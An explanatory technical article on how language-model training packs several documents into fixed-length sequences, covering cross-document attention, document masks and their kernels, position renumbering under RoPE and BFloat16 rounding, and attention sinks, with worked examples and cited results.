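# Sequence packing, document masks and attention across documents in transformer training

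## What is sequence packing, and why can tokens attend across documents?

Sequence packing is a way of preparing text for training language models. Developers train these models on sequences of a fixed length. Most documents are shorter than that, so a packing program joins several end to end until the sequence is full. These documents are usually unrelated. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks in which each token (a word or part of a word) takes in information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Unless developers block it, a token in one document can take in information from earlier documents in the same sequence.

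### Tokens, batches and padding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A document is one item in the training data, such as a web page, an encyclopedia article or a source code file. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process together. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and, at each position, produces a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that followed.

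Processors handle many sequences at a time, in a batch. A batch is a rectangular table of numbers, so its rows must all be the same length, but documents vary widely in length. The simplest remedy is padding, which fills the short rows with dummy tokens. These tokens don't count towards the loss, but they still take time to process. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, counted the padding in the Wikipedia data for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At a sequence length of 512 tokens, 4.17 billion of the 8.33 billion tokens were padding. For a set of short sentences from the GLUE benchmark, at a length of 128, 89% of the tokens were padding.

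### Queries, keys and attention weights

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that run side by side. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together determine how much token *i* takes from token *j*, and the value of token *j* is what it takes. In symbols:

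$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \in A(i)} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \in A(i)} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key. (Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, large dot products would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.) The middle formula is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Without masks, the computation for the whole sequence is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})V$.

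Suppose a token may attend to three tokens and its scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so in exact arithmetic a head gives every permitted token some weight, however small.

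The set $A(i)$ contains the tokens that token *i* may attend to, and a mask is a rule that determines this set. Language models that predict the next token use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens in the sequence. Without this mask, the model could use the token it has to predict. Programs usually enforce a mask by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

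An attention map shows the attention weights of one head. Its rows are the attending tokens and its columns are the attended tokens, so each row adds up to one. Under a causal mask, every cell above the diagonal is empty. Strong cells along the diagonal show tokens attending to themselves or their near neighbours, while a vertical stripe shows many later tokens attending to the same token. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention although it carries little content. It produces the "vertical" pattern that Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Gu and colleagues, like many others, use "attention scores" for the numbers after the softmax, which are called attention weights here.

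### From padding to packing

Sequence packing places several documents end to end in each fixed-length training sequence, which replaces most of the padding with text. The common method, concatenate-then-split, joins all the documents into one long string of tokens, with a separator token such as end-of-text between them, and cuts the string into sequences of the fixed length. Because the cuts ignore document boundaries, a sequence can start in the middle of a document.

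*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, describes a variant of packing that avoids using compute on padding. The data pipeline took stretches of text from the documents, added a beginning-of-sequence and an end-of-sequence token to each, and joined ten of them. It then cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discarded the last piece if it was too short.

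Concatenate-then-split wastes almost nothing, but it splits documents across windows. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a window of eight tokens and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24, which splits the first three documents. Only the 14-token document had to be split, because it is longer than the window.

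Their alternative, best-fit packing, first cuts only the documents longer than the window, which here gives pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. It then sorts all pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. The piece of 8 fills a sequence by itself. The pieces of 7, 6 and 5 each start a new one, the document of 3 tokens goes in with the 5, and the document of 2 goes in with the 6. This gives four sequences with one padding token. Concatenate-then-split also needs four sequences for these 31 tokens.

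Packing documents into the fewest possible sequences is a bin-packing problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for billions of documents. Best-fit packing is an approximation that works well because real corpora contain many short documents that can fill the gaps. On RefinedWeb, a web dataset of roughly a billion documents, best-fit packing at 2,048 tokens produced 6,253 more sequences than the roughly 260 million that concatenation produced, an increase of 0.0024%. It is also fast because it tracks only which amounts of free space exist, not every open sequence. It packed a billion documents in about three hours on a single processor thread.

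Cutting a document does damage when later text depends on earlier text that has ended up in another sequence. If a variable is defined in one sequence and used in the next, the model is trained to use undefined names. Ding and colleagues support this with a small mathematical model in which the first token is a fair coin flip and every later token repeats it with a fixed probability *p* above one half. A predictor trained on whole sequences assigns probability *p* to the second token matching the first. A predictor trained on sequences missing their first token treats the first token it sees as one of the later ones, so with *p* = 0.8 it assigns a match probability of only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More training data does not correct this error, which shrinks only as the predictor sees more tokens of the same sequence.

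Ding and colleagues pre-trained models with 13 billion parameters on text and models with 7 billion on code, once with each way of packing. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, best-fit packing raised the average score on reading comprehension from 46.71% to 48.92%. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of generated programs with an undefined name fell from 9.52% to 3.97%. On commonsense and factual questions that the model must answer from memory, the average rose only from 64.38% to 64.84%. Ding and colleagues suggest that common facts occur in so many documents that losing one copy hardly matters.

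Bin packing had come into use earlier, in training BERT. Krell and colleagues worked from a histogram of sequence lengths, which is much smaller than the dataset. One of their two algorithms lists the combinations of up to three lengths that add up to exactly 512, such as 128, 128 and 256, and solves for how often to use each. Real tokens then made up 99.7% of the packed data, compared with about 78% from joining sequences as they arrived, and training ran about twice as fast. BERT has no causal mask, so tokens from different sequences packed together could attend to each other in both directions. Krell and colleagues called this "cross-contamination" and blocked it with a mask.

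Both families of methods are in use in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows Ding and colleagues in packing documents to limit truncation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps concatenate-then-split but cuts long documents at different places on each pass over the data, and shuffles the pieces before packing so that parts of the same document do not cluster. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses best-fit packing and credits it with reducing hallucinations that come from "spurious cross-document context". That explanation is doubtful, because Ding and colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping documents whole. Best-fit packing still puts unrelated documents side by side and does not by itself prevent attention between them.

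### Two likelihoods for the same sequence

Packing thus involves two decisions, as *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out for models that learn from patients' health records: which items share a sequence, and whether attention crosses the boundaries between them. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, write the second decision as a choice between two likelihoods, that is, two ways of computing the probability that the model gives to a packed sequence *C*. With a causal mask alone it is

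$$P(C) = \prod_{i=1}^{|C|} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the *i*-th token of the sequence. The condition reaches back to the start of the sequence, through every document on the way. The alternative is

$$P(C) = \prod_{i=1}^{|C|} P(x_i \mid x_{b(i)}, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $b(i)$ is the position at which the document of token *i* begins; for the first token of a document the condition is empty. Here the condition starts afresh with each document, and the probability of the packed sequence is the product of the probabilities of its documents. Training minimises the negative logarithm of one expression or the other, so the choice changes what the model learns to predict from.

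The second likelihood requires a document mask, the added rule that a token may attend only to tokens in its own document. Other names for it are intra-document masking and, after its shape, a block-diagonal mask. How to build the mask and whether to restart position numbers at each document are separate questions.

A transformer computes the first likelihood by default. The attention formula does not refer to documents, and the causal mask compares only positions. A token in the third document of a sequence can therefore attend to every token in the first, because they all come earlier. Attention from a token in one document to tokens of an earlier document in the same packed sequence is called cross-document attention. The separator does not prevent it, because the attention formula treats a separator like any other token, with a key and a value.

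The use of document masks varies, even within one laboratory. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes pre-training on packed documents without a document mask, though DeepSeek did block attention between packed examples during fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V4, the company used such a mask in pre-training as well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes packing its ordinary web text into windows of 2,048 tokens under standard causal attention.

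### How much of the map is cross-document

For example, a packed sequence of eight tokens might hold the three documents "The cat sat", "Prices rose" and "Add two eggs". For simplicity, each word is one token and there are no separators. In the table below, each row is an attending token. "Own" marks attention within the same document, "cross" marks attention to an earlier document, and a dash marks attention that the causal mask forbids.

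| | The | cat | sat | Prices | rose | Add | two | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | own | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| cat | own | own | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| sat | own | own | own | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prices | cross | cross | cross | own | – | – | – | – |
| rose | cross | cross | cross | own | own | – | – | – |
| Add | cross | cross | cross | cross | cross | own | – | – |
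| two | cross | cross | cross | cross | cross | own | own | – |
| eggs | cross | cross | cross | cross | cross | own | own | own |

The causal mask allows 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 cells. A document mask allows only the 15 cells in the three triangles along the diagonal, which have 6, 3 and 6 cells. The other 21 cells are cross-document, with 6 in the rows of the second document and 15 in the rows of the third. When the model predicts "eggs" under the causal mask alone, the likelihood conditions on all seven preceding words, including five from the other two documents. Under the document mask, it conditions only on "Add two".

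In longer sequences, an even larger share of the allowed cells is cross-document. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens. If eight documents of 1,024 tokens fill such a sequence, the causal mask allows 33,558,528 cells. The eight triangles of the document mask contain 4,198,400 of them. The other 29,360,128, about 87.5%, are cross-document.

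For long documents, the share of cross-document cells is close to one minus the sum of the squares of the fractions of the window that each document fills. With *k* equal documents, the share is about 1 − 1/*k*. If one document fills three quarters of the window and another fills the rest, it is only about 37.5%. A corpus of short web pages therefore produces far more cross-document cells than a corpus of books.

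These figures count permitted cells, not attention weight. The weights in each row sum to one, however many cells the row contains. If every token in the 8,192-token example spread its weight evenly over all permitted tokens, an average of about 75% would go to earlier documents. This is lower than the 87.5% found by counting cells because the short rows near the start count as much as the long ones. Trained heads do not spread their weight evenly, and a head could in principle put nearly all of it on tokens in the current document.

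### GPT-3's reason for leaving out the document mask

The best-known defence of unmasked packing appears in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues always trained on full windows of 2,048 tokens and packed several documents into a sequence when the documents were shorter (Appendix B). These sequences were "not masked in any special way", but an end-of-text token separated the documents. They argued that this token gives the model the information it needs to infer that the text before it is unrelated to the text after it. In their view, this allowed efficient training without a separate mask for each sequence.

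The argument for letting tokens attend across documents is partly about engineering and partly about learning. On the engineering side, a causal mask is the same for every sequence of a given length, whereas a document mask depends on where the document boundaries fall. Zhao and colleagues found that document masks still raised concerns about efficiency in 2024, when causal masking without document boundaries was standard practice for models of this kind.

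The claim that the model learns to use the separator is less secure. To use it, the model must learn, in many heads and layers, to give low scores to keys on the far side of the separator. Brown and colleagues do not report measuring whether GPT-3 learned to do this, or comparing it with a masked model. A year later, Krell and colleagues wrote that a separator token alone was not sufficient for BERT. Later experiments have tested the assumption that a model with a separator will learn to disregard the unrelated text before it.

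## How is a document mask built, and should positions restart?

A document mask requires the packing program to pass on where each document begins, and every layer that mixes tokens to use this information. Developers must also choose whether position numbers continue through the whole sequence or restart at each document. With the position encoding that most current models use, this choice should make no difference once a document mask is in place, but in practice it can make a small difference because training hardware rounds numbers.

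### From document numbers to attention weights

The packing program first gives every token the number of its document. For the sequence made of "The cat sat", "Prices rose" and "Add two eggs", the numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Pre-training*, write this as a function φ, where φ(*i*) is the document number of token *i*. For a model that predicts the next token, the mask is then a table with one row for each query and one column for each key:

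$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \phi(i) = \phi(j) \text{ and } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition keeps attention within the document, and the second is the ordinary causal mask. The attention layer adds $M_{ij}$ to the score $s_{ij}$ before applying the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a forbidden token gets no weight and adds nothing to the softmax denominator.

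Suppose the token "two" has scores of 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 for the seven tokens from "The" to itself. Under the causal mask alone, it gives a weight of 0.11 to "Add", 0.30 to itself and a total of 0.59 to the two unrelated documents. With the document mask, "Add" gets 0.27 and "two" gets 0.73. The weight on "two" is about 2.7 times the weight on "Add" in both cases, because in the first layer the mask removes the competing tokens without changing the remaining scores. In later layers those scores also change, because the vectors that produce them no longer contain anything from other documents.

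The order of the steps matters. If a program set forbidden weights to zero after the softmax, the row for "two" would sum to only 0.41, and the scores of unrelated tokens would still affect the result by changing that sum.

With a document mask, the first token of each document can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. A packed sequence has one such token per document, which matters for attention sinks.

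NVIDIA's documentation for the packing module *nemo_automodel.components.models.common.packing* marks padding with zero, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0. If the program forbids all attention to padding, a padding token may have no token it can attend to. Every exponential in its row is then zero, and the softmax divides zero by zero. *Concertina* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots, avoids this by letting each invalid position attend to itself.

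Even with a document mask, the loss would still train the model to predict the first token of one document from the text of an unrelated one. This is because the end-of-text token can attend to the whole document it closes, and its target is the first token of the next document. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, leaves the first token of each new document out of the loss, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

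### Full masks and faster kernels

The direct way to apply the rule is to build the whole table *M*. The algorithm in *Regret Pre-training* does this by comparing the document numbers of all pairs of positions, so its time and memory both grow with the square of the sequence length. At two bytes per cell, the table takes about 134 megabytes for 8,192 tokens and about 34 gigabytes for 131,072.

Faster methods avoid storing the table by using specialised kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, processes the attention map in small tiles and never stores all of it. Its variable-length version takes a list of boundaries instead of a mask. For the example sequence, the list is 0, 3, 5, 8, the running total of the document lengths. The kernel computes causal attention separately for tokens 1 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 8, so it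 skips the cells that pair tokens from different documents.

FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, takes a short function written by the developer that returns true or false for a given query and key. It compiles this function into a kernel that can skip blocks of cells where the result is always false. The function can describe patterns that a list of lengths cannot. According to *Sample packing*, a page in the documentation for PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune, the library uses FlexAttention to apply document masks automatically whenever a user turns on packing. On hardware that does not support FlexAttention, torchtune falls back on standard PyTorch attention with the same mask.

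This flexibility takes extra computing time. According to *CompileMask* (2026), FlexAttention finds the blocks it can skip by evaluating the mask rule on every cell, once per training step, and all layers share the result. For one type of mask at a length of 16,000 tokens, finding these blocks took 4.5% to 5.8% of the attention time in a 36-layer model, compared with 1.1% for CompileMask's own method. *FlashMask-3* (2026) reports that its kernel computed attention 55.3% faster than FlexAttention on average, across several types of mask and sequence lengths. These figures cover attention alone, so the effect on a whole training run is smaller.

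The speed of a whole training run depends much more on how the document mask is implemented than on the mask itself. In their 2024 study of sequence composition, Zhao and colleagues measured pre-training speed on 128 A100 GPUs. Compared with plain causal masking in FlashAttention2, a document mask in the same kernel reduced speed by 4%. Supplying the mask as a full table to xFormers, another attention library, reduced it by 32%, and the standard PyTorch implementation reduced it by 52%. The last two figures include the slowdown from giving up FlashAttention2.

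*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil and English model with 2.5 billion parameters. The program splits each packed sequence at its end-of-text tokens and passes the boundaries to the kernel. On a single test GPU, masking slowed training by about 2%, an even smaller slowdown than in the earlier work.

A mask that removes most of the cells can still slow training, because skipping cells saves little work in short windows and handling many short documents adds overhead. By a rough count, attention between pairs of tokens makes up only about 7% of the arithmetic operations at 2,048 tokens in a model like the 1.3-billion-parameter one that Zhao and colleagues trained.

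The balance reverses in long windows, where the same count gives about 70% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 131,072 tokens. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a variant of the document mask cut long-context training time by more than half compared with full causal attention.

### Checking that the mask works

A mistake in passing document boundaries to the attention kernel may not cause an error. If a model's code ignores the list of document lengths, the kernel computes ordinary causal attention over the whole sequence. NVIDIA's module therefore checks before training that the model can receive the lengths, and stops if the model cannot.

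Kumaresan and colleagues tested the result by running a document through the model alone and then again after another document in the same sequence. They compared the logits, the raw outputs that the model turns into next-token probabilities. The logits differed by 0.00000 with the document mask and by 1.89 with plain causal attention.

A difference above zero does not always mean that information has leaked, because different ways of computing attention round differently. Wang and colleagues found that one method of spreading attention over several GPUs changed logits by up to 0.75 on the same input. A stricter test would keep the computation fixed and replace the earlier document with different text of the same length. Any consistent change in the model's outputs on the later document would then have to come from the earlier one's content.

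### Recurrent and convolutional layers

Some recent models combine attention with layers that pass information along the sequence in other ways. These layers have no attention scores, so there is nothing for the mask to set to minus infinity. One example is Mamba, a recurrent design whose equations appear in *Beyond State Capacity* (2026):

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{T} h_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$$

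Here $x_t$ is the input at token *t*, $y_t$ is the output, and the state $h_t$, which depends on $h_{t-1}$, summarises everything so far. At the first token of a new document, $h_{t-1}$ still summarises the previous document, and $\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of that summary carries over into $h_t$.

The model computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token, so it could learn to make this number large at a separator and erase most of the state. It cannot erase the whole state, because the exponential of a finite number is never exactly zero. To separate the documents completely, the training program has to set the state to zero at each boundary.

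*Teach with Blinks* (2026) describes how the state of one packed sequence leaks into the next without a reset in Qwen3.5, which combines ordinary attention with recurrent layers called gated delta-rule layers. NVIDIA's module passes document boundaries to the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear to prevent this.

Convolutions cause a smaller leak. A short convolution combines each token with the few tokens before it, so if it covers four tokens, the first three tokens of a document mix with the end of the previous document. *MaBERT* (2026), which describes a model that alternates Mamba and transformer layers, discusses the same effect with padding. The convolution changes only the real tokens next to the padding, but later attention layers can spread the change through the rest of the text. In a packed sequence, a document mask would keep the change from spreading beyond the affected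 document, but it would not undo the mixing at the boundary.

### Why restarting positions should change nothing

The other choice is how to number positions. For the example sequence, the two options are:

| | The | cat | sat | Prices | rose | Add | two | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
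| Restarted positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so some respond to small differences in position and others to large ones.

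For one pair with speed θ, let $R_i$ be the rotation by the angle $i\theta$. The part of the score that comes from this pair, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, is

$$(R_i q)^{T}(R_j k) = q^{T} R_i^{T} R_j k = q^{T} R_{j-i}\, k$$

The last step works because $R_i^{T}$ undoes the rotation $R_i$. Rotating back by $i\theta$ and forward by $j\theta$ is the same as rotating once by $(j-i)\theta$, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the sequence. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) gives the same derivation.

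With RoPE, adding a constant Δ to all positions has no effect, since $(j+\Delta)-(i+\Delta) = j-i$. Restarting positions shifts each document by its own constant, subtracting 3 from both positions in "Prices rose" and 5 from all three in "Add two eggs". Under a document mask, the query and key of every permitted cell belong to the same document, so both shift by the same amount and their score stays the same. RoPE does not rotate the values, so the outputs also stay the same, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

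The argument fails without a document mask. The tokens "sat" and "Add" are three positions apart in the sequence, but after a restart "sat" is at position 2 and "Add" at position 0, so the earlier token appears to come two positions after the later one. Within a single document, a causal model never attends to a token at a later position. Restarting positions while allowing cross-document attention therefore changes what the model computes.

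It also fails for models that add a separate learned vector for each position, as BERT did. Positions 0 and 5 have different vectors in these models, so restarting positions changes the input even with a document mask.

### How rounding breaks the rule

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but training usually uses BFloat16, a 16-bit number format. BFloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, according to the online explainer *Defeating the trainer-generator*. With so few fraction bits, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%.

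In the training code that Wang and colleagues used, RoPE rotates queries and keys in Float32. FlashAttention2 requires them in BFloat16, which is less precise, so the code rounds each vector after rotation, and the rounding error depends on the rotation angle. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes the same arrangement in fused kernels, which keep RoPE's intermediate values in Float32 and store only the rotated queries and keys in BFloat16.

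Rounding can slightly change the score between two tokens when their positions shift, even if the distance between them stays the same. For example, if the query and key are both (1, 0) in a single pair of dimensions and rotate by one radian per position, the exact score for tokens two positions apart is the cosine of 2, or −0.4161. When the program rounds the rotated vectors to BFloat16, the score is −0.4154 for positions 5 and 3 and −0.4156 for positions 21 and 19.

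Wang and colleagues measured how adding different constants to all the positions changed the attention weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 50 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The weights stayed the same with Float32 but changed with BFloat16, and the BFloat16 changes were much larger in the trained model than in one with random parameters.

Most of the change came from the first token in the sequence. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the results for the remaining tokens nearly matched the theory. The error in the first token's scores also grew as the texts were lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest a link with attention sinks, which is plausible because a small error in a token's score shifts more weight when that token receives a large share of the attention.

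A different BFloat16 fault affects the position numbers. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes it in MegaBeam, a 7-billion-parameter model for long texts. When the model had to repeat a number from a long text, it dropped the last digit, giving 741811 instead of 7418118. The program calculated RoPE in BFloat16, which can represent every whole number up to 256 but only every 512th between 65,536 and 131,072, so hundreds of neighbouring tokens can get the same position. Calculating RoPE in Float32 solved this problem, but it does not remove the error that Wang and colleagues studied, which arises after a correct rotation.

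### Does restarting improve the model?

To test whether the rounding error affects performance, Wang and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on long sequences. They trained four versions for 2,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, code, books and other text. The first version used full causal attention, which allows cross-document attention. The second and third used a document mask, with continuous positions in the second and restarted positions in the third. The fourth used AnchorAttention, their own method, in which all documents share one first token.

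They tested the models on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long text or following a chain of variable assignments. They left out two of its 13 tasks because Llama 2 struggled with them even in short texts. Scores moved up and down during training, so they averaged five checkpoints from the last 50 steps. These are the results for training sequences of 128,000 tokens, with the length of the test text at the top of each column:

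| Attention during training | 128K | 64K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full causal attention | 62.75 | 70.56 | 71.38 | 81.65 | 83.61 | 88.85 |
| Document mask, continuous positions | 64.31 | 70.87 | 72.07 | 82.60 | 84.11 | 88.98 |
| Document mask, restarted positions | 65.75 | 73.34 | 73.30 | 82.82 | 84.43 | 90.01 |
| AnchorAttention | 66.15 | 77.69 | 74.28 | 83.67 | 86.41 | 90.60 |

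At 128K, restarting positions added 1.44 points, almost as much as the 1.56 points from the document mask. The effect was weaker on the other two datasets. On a version of SlimPajama with more long documents, restarting raised the 128K score by 0.14 points. With training sequences of 64,000 tokens, it raised the 64K score by 0.06 and lowered the 32K score by 0.52. Across all three datasets, restarting raised the score in 14 of 17 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.6 points.

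Other tests gave mixed results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, restarting positions raised the score with one dataset and lowered it with the other two. With the 128K SlimPajama data, the score fell from 39.49 to 37.42.

It is difficult to tell how much of the RULER gain is due to chance. The two numbering schemes are equivalent in exact arithmetic, so if the training runs were otherwise identical, only rounding can have made the models differ. But small rounding differences can make two training runs diverge even when neither method is better. Averaging five late checkpoints from the same run does not measure this variation. Measuring it would take several runs of each version, which Wang and colleagues considered too expensive.

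Wang and colleagues hypothesize that under BFloat16, the first token's position number works partly as an absolute position. Continuous numbering gives the first token of each document in a packed sequence a different position, which could confuse the model. Restarting the numbering puts each of these tokens at the first position. They say this hypothesis needs further research.

Even so, restarting is a sensible default for a model with RoPE and a document mask. It takes almost no extra work and gives each document the same position numbers it would have alone. Kumaresan and colleagues, Reflection (for Beam) and PyTorch (in torchtune) all restart positions. Zhao and colleagues kept positions continuous in their 2024 experiments. Some training programs also use restarted position numbers to detect document boundaries, so changing the numbering can change the mask.

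### One first token for all documents

AnchorAttention takes a different approach to the first-token problem. Instead of giving every document its own first token at a consistent position, it gives them all the same one. A beginning-of-sequence token, called the anchor, stands at the start of the packed sequence, and every later token may attend to it. Otherwise the document mask applies as usual. With the anchor as token 1, token *i* may attend to token *j* if

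$$j \le i \quad \text{and} \quad \big(\phi(i) = \phi(j) \ \text{ or } \ j = 1\big)$$

An anchor token that all documents can attend to does not pass information between them. No token comes before the anchor, so under the causal mask it can attend only to itself. In the first layer, its output depends only on its own value vector, so its input to the second layer is the same whatever the documents contain. The same reasoning holds for every later layer.

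The shared token must come before all the documents. A separator between the first and second documents can attend to the first, so sharing it with the second would leak information. In a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, even a shared first token would leak information between documents, because it could attend to all of them.

AnchorAttention uses continuous positions, so the distance between a token and the anchor depends on how many tokens came before the current document. The model could in principle use this distance to infer the total length of the earlier documents, but not their content.

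This distance also makes the results harder to explain. AnchorAttention scored higher than the document mask with restarted positions in all 17 RULER comparisons, by about 1.6 points on average, a more consistent gain than restarting alone gave. But AnchorAttention does more than correct a rounding error. It also trains the model on long distances, even when all the documents are short. With an ordinary document mask, no token attends further back than the start of its own document, however the positions are numbered. With AnchorAttention, tokens near the end of a long packed sequence attend to an anchor more than 100,000 positions away. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it would exist in exact arithmetic too.

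AnchorAttention also raised the 128K score on the three other models tested, from 34.02 to 51.49 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 45.64 to 47.46 for Mistral-7B, and from 33.56 to 34.32 for a small Qwen model. These comparisons are with full causal attention, so they do not separate the benefit of the shared token from the benefit of keeping documents apart.

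## Which token absorbs spare attention in a packed sequence?

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when none of the tokens it can attend to are relevant. Trained heads usually put the spare weight on an attention sink, most often the first token. Adding a document mask to a causally masked packed sequence gives each document its own first token, instead of one for the whole sequence. The mask therefore affects where sinks can form and can also affect how strong they are.

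### Why heads need somewhere to put attention

Many attention heads perform a narrow function that doesn't apply at most tokens. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the smallest value vector in the text. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so putting 0.9 of the weight on a vector near zero shrinks the other tokens' contribution to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, which almost switches the head off.

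Gu and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first token's key and value are much shorter than those of other tokens. Despite its short key, the token gets high scores because later tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as the key, and a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved from the first token to that key, and the model performed as well as before.

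The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens stored, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Storing the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model depended much more on those positions than on the words in them.

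According to Xiao and colleagues, training can easily turn the first tokens into sinks because every later token can attend to them under a causal mask. They attribute the need for several initial tokens to the way the training data was packed. Llama 2's training program put a start token before each paragraph and then cut the text into sequences, so each sequence began with a nearly random token. Xiao and colleagues argue that the model learned to spread the sink over several positions because it had no consistent first token.

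The experiment used models with 160 million parameters. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every sample needed to store only that token to reach a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token stored and 18.05 with two. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the ordinary model needed just two tokens and the second lowered perplexity by only 0.44.

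### Measuring a sink

Gu and colleagues turned the visual pattern into a number. For a text of *T* tokens, they first compute the average weight that token *k* receives in one head from itself and all later tokens. The sink rate is the share of heads, across all layers, in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\alpha_k^{h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_k^{h} > \varepsilon}{\text{number of heads}}$$

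They set ε to 0.3, which is strict but not very sensitive to the length of the text, and used texts of 64 tokens. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold.

The text length has to stay fixed because the first token can attend only to itself, and this weight of 1 raises the average more in short texts. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average weight of 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens, well below the threshold. In a text of nine tokens, the same head would give it 0.31 and count as having a sink.

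In a packed sequence with a document mask, the formula also has to average the attention a token receives over only the tokens of the same document. Suppose the mask separates eight documents of equal length, and every head gives the first token of each document an average of 0.8 of the weight within that document. If the average covers the whole sequence, its first token receives only 0.1, because seven eighths of the tokens cannot attend to it. The sink rate would then be zero despite eight strong sinks.

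Gu and colleagues used this measure to test the role of the softmax. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with ordinary softmax attention and one with a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently of the others. The sink rate was 45.11% with the softmax and 2.46% with the sigmoid. The loss was slightly worse with the sigmoid, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

### Changing the training data moves the sink

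Gu and colleagues also replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one. Their models had about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, and trained on 5 billion tokens. The first token's sink rate rose from 18.18% with normal data to 27.03%, so the sink does not depend on what the first token means.

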